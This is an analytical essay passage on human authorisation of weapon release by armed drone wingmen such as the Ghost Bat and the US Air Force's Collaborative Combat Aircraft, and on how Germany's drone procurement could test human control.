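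This public account clearly describes a human decision, although Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement". The crew of one aircraft had identified the target, and a person in another had approved the attack. Boeing used "autonomous" to describe the flying and positioning, so a reader who knows only the headline would misjudge the human role. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) celebrated the test on its website but did not say who had authorised the shot.

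An earlier demonstration with two Ghost Bats and an E-7A had covered the start of the targeting cycle, from "find" to "target". Boeing's programme director explained in Defense News' *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026) that the missile test covered "engage" and "assess". He wanted to show that mixed teams could cover the whole mission. But errors can arise where one step passes its result to the next. If the drones find the wrong aircraft in one trial and a fighter crew supplies the right one in the next, both trials can succeed even though the full sequence would have failed.

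In 2026 the Ghost Bat also dropped a bomb on a ground target in California. UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time* reports that Boeing didn't disclose whether the bomb hit its target. A Boeing employee at a ground station authorised the release, according to Panorama's *Il drone da combattimento di Boeing supera un nuovo test*. That is reasonable on a test range, where the company knows the aircraft best. In combat, someone in the military chain of command would have to authorise the release, and a test with a company operator can't show whether that person would understand the display.

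### "Within pilot-defined parameters"

The US Air Force calls its own remote carriers Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). It has ordered two types into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A became the first CCA to fire a missile. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the missile was inert and the target existed only as data.

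According to Anduril, its software received the track of a target, an operator beyond the horizon ordered the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired (*In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, Breaking Defense, 2026). The YFQ-42A later fired a missile from its internal weapons bay in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft executed the operator's commands precisely.

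The Air Force's statement on the first shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), leaves the decision to release any weapon "exclusively with a human operator". In it, General Dale White says the tests confirm that these aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

Both can be true. A pilot could select one enemy aircraft and let the carrier choose the best moment to fire, or mark out an area of airspace and let the carrier attack anything there that fits a description. Either arrangement would use pilot-defined parameters, but under the Pentagon's directive only the second would normally need the senior review. Anduril's July description fits the first. The general's phrase would fit either, so a company could meet it with either of two very different aircraft.

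The public accounts of the July test also omit how long the operator had, what the display showed, and whether the operator could still cancel the order, all of which a test of human control would have to measure. The Air Force's chief of staff, Kenneth Wilsbach, declined to give details on security grounds. Some secrecy is justified, but the Air Force could publish how many simulated orders it tested and how many times the aircraft fired without a valid order, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

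### A use case in the air

All of these missile shots were aimed at aircraft or at data representing aircraft, while the FCAS panel's worked example was a search for trucks. Air combat makes human authorisation harder in one way and easier in another. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that most air combat now happens at long range because sensors and missiles have improved.

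Suppose a crewed fighter flies 40 kilometres behind an armed remote carrier. The carrier's radar detects an unknown aircraft at 100 kilometres. The two approach each other at 600 metres per second, and both carry missiles that are effective at 60 kilometres. (These figures, and the others in this example, are invented.) They reach that range after

(100 − 60) km / 0.6 km per second ≈ 67 seconds.

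If the software needs 30 seconds to identify the aircraft and the link takes two seconds, the pilot has about 35 seconds, which is enough for a considered decision if the pilot isn't busy with something else. But a stealthy aircraft that the radar detects only at 65 kilometres is in range after eight seconds, so the pilot has to decide before the software has identified it.

In the launcher search, designers could gain time by having a satellite or drone watch the trucks beforehand. But an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres a minute, so a picture taken hours earlier doesn't show where it is now. For aircraft, the extra time has to come from better radar, faster identification or a decision to keep more distance.

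Because nobody is on board, an uncrewed carrier can also gain time in a way a crewed fighter cannot, by turning away or even letting the other side shoot first. Breaking Defense reports that a CCA costs a third of an F-35A, whose average price is around $83 million, so waiting too long might mean losing an aircraft worth about $28 million. That is a lot of money, but losing it is much easier to accept than losing a pilot. A designer can therefore require a carrier to hold fire against an unidentified aircraft more often than anyone could ask of a crewed fighter. The argument fails if the carrier is protecting the fighter behind it, because a pilot's life is then at stake.

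Air combat is easier than ground attack in that fewer civilians are present. Governments usually close the airspace over a battlefield to airliners, and the pilot doesn't have to guess who is inside a farmhouse, although wreckage can still fall on one. Air combat is also easier to test. Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the test pilot school, said in *Air Force, DARPA* that his team chose dogfighting partly because its training rules and rules of engagement are well known, which gave the testers benchmarks.

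But the rare mistakes can kill many people. Suppose a strike in a village has a 2% chance of killing four bystanders, and a long-range shot has a 0.04% chance of hitting an airliner and killing all 200 people on board. The second error is 50 times less likely, but the expected number of deaths is the same, 0.08 per attack. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision, so requiring a person's approval is not enough to prevent such an error.

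What the pilot approves therefore matters as much as whether the pilot approves:

| The pilot approves | The carrier decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at one aircraft, now | How to fly | The approval arrives too late to be of use |
| One tracked aircraft, for the next 30 seconds | When and from where to fire | The software confuses this track with another aircraft's |
| Any aircraft in an area that fits a description | Which aircraft to attack, and when | An airliner with a broken transponder fits the description |

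The option in the middle row is probably the best compromise for long-range combat. The pilot uses the 35 seconds to decide whether the aircraft is an enemy, which needs a person, and leaves the timing to software, which is better at it. This option needs its own requirement that the approval shall lapse whenever the software can no longer confirm that it is following the same aircraft.

Testers can check this in a simulator by having an enemy aircraft approved for attack cross paths with an airliner 500 times at different angles. A single shot at the airliner fails the test. Even 500 clean runs would only show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.6%. That limit is far too high for airliners, so the team would need many thousands of runs or a second safeguard, such as a check against civil flight data.

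### A German drone that is still on paper

Germany could soon apply all of this to the reusable armed drone its air force wants to fly with the Eurofighter and the F-35, which it calls the *Jagdbomberdrohne*, or fighter-bomber drone. The original plan was to buy 12 Boeing Ghost Bats first, for around €820 million, and have them in service in 2029. Confidential papers that Politico obtained concluded that no available aircraft met all the German requirements, according to Mediafax's *Germania riscă să rateze termenul din 2029 pentru introducerea dronelor de luptă*. Procurement officials also doubted that Boeing could adapt the Ghost Bat for ground attack in time.

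*Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Germany dropped the direct purchase in October 2026 in favour of a broader competition, which will probably run into the next decade. Fakti.bg's *Germany changes course for its new unmanned fighter* lists the likely competitors. Airbus offers the Valkyrie with the American company Kratos and is also developing a heavier drone called Ravenstorm. Helsing and Hensoldt are working on the CA-1 Europa, and Boeing can still enter the Ghost Bat. Trials should begin in 2027.

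Airbus and Helsing, both involved in FCAS, could therefore become competitors. Airbus has experience of the ethics panel, and Helsing has an AI that has already flown a fighter. Mediafax and Fakti.bg report on price, deadlines, missions and work for German industry. Neither mentions a requirement about who authorises the use of weapons or what the aircraft does when its link fails, though the confidential papers may contain one.

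If they don't, the ministry could use the delay to make human control part of the trials, since it hasn't announced the budget, the number of aircraft or the exact form of the competition. Each competitor could fly the same mission, with planted false targets, crossing tracks and a link that fails at random, and hand over a record of every approval and every simulated release. A company whose drone fires at the wrong aircraft would then lose points in the same scoring that covers range and price. Once the contract is signed, the ministry would have to pay for changes to human control, and it would have fewer competitors to turn to if the manufacturer refused.
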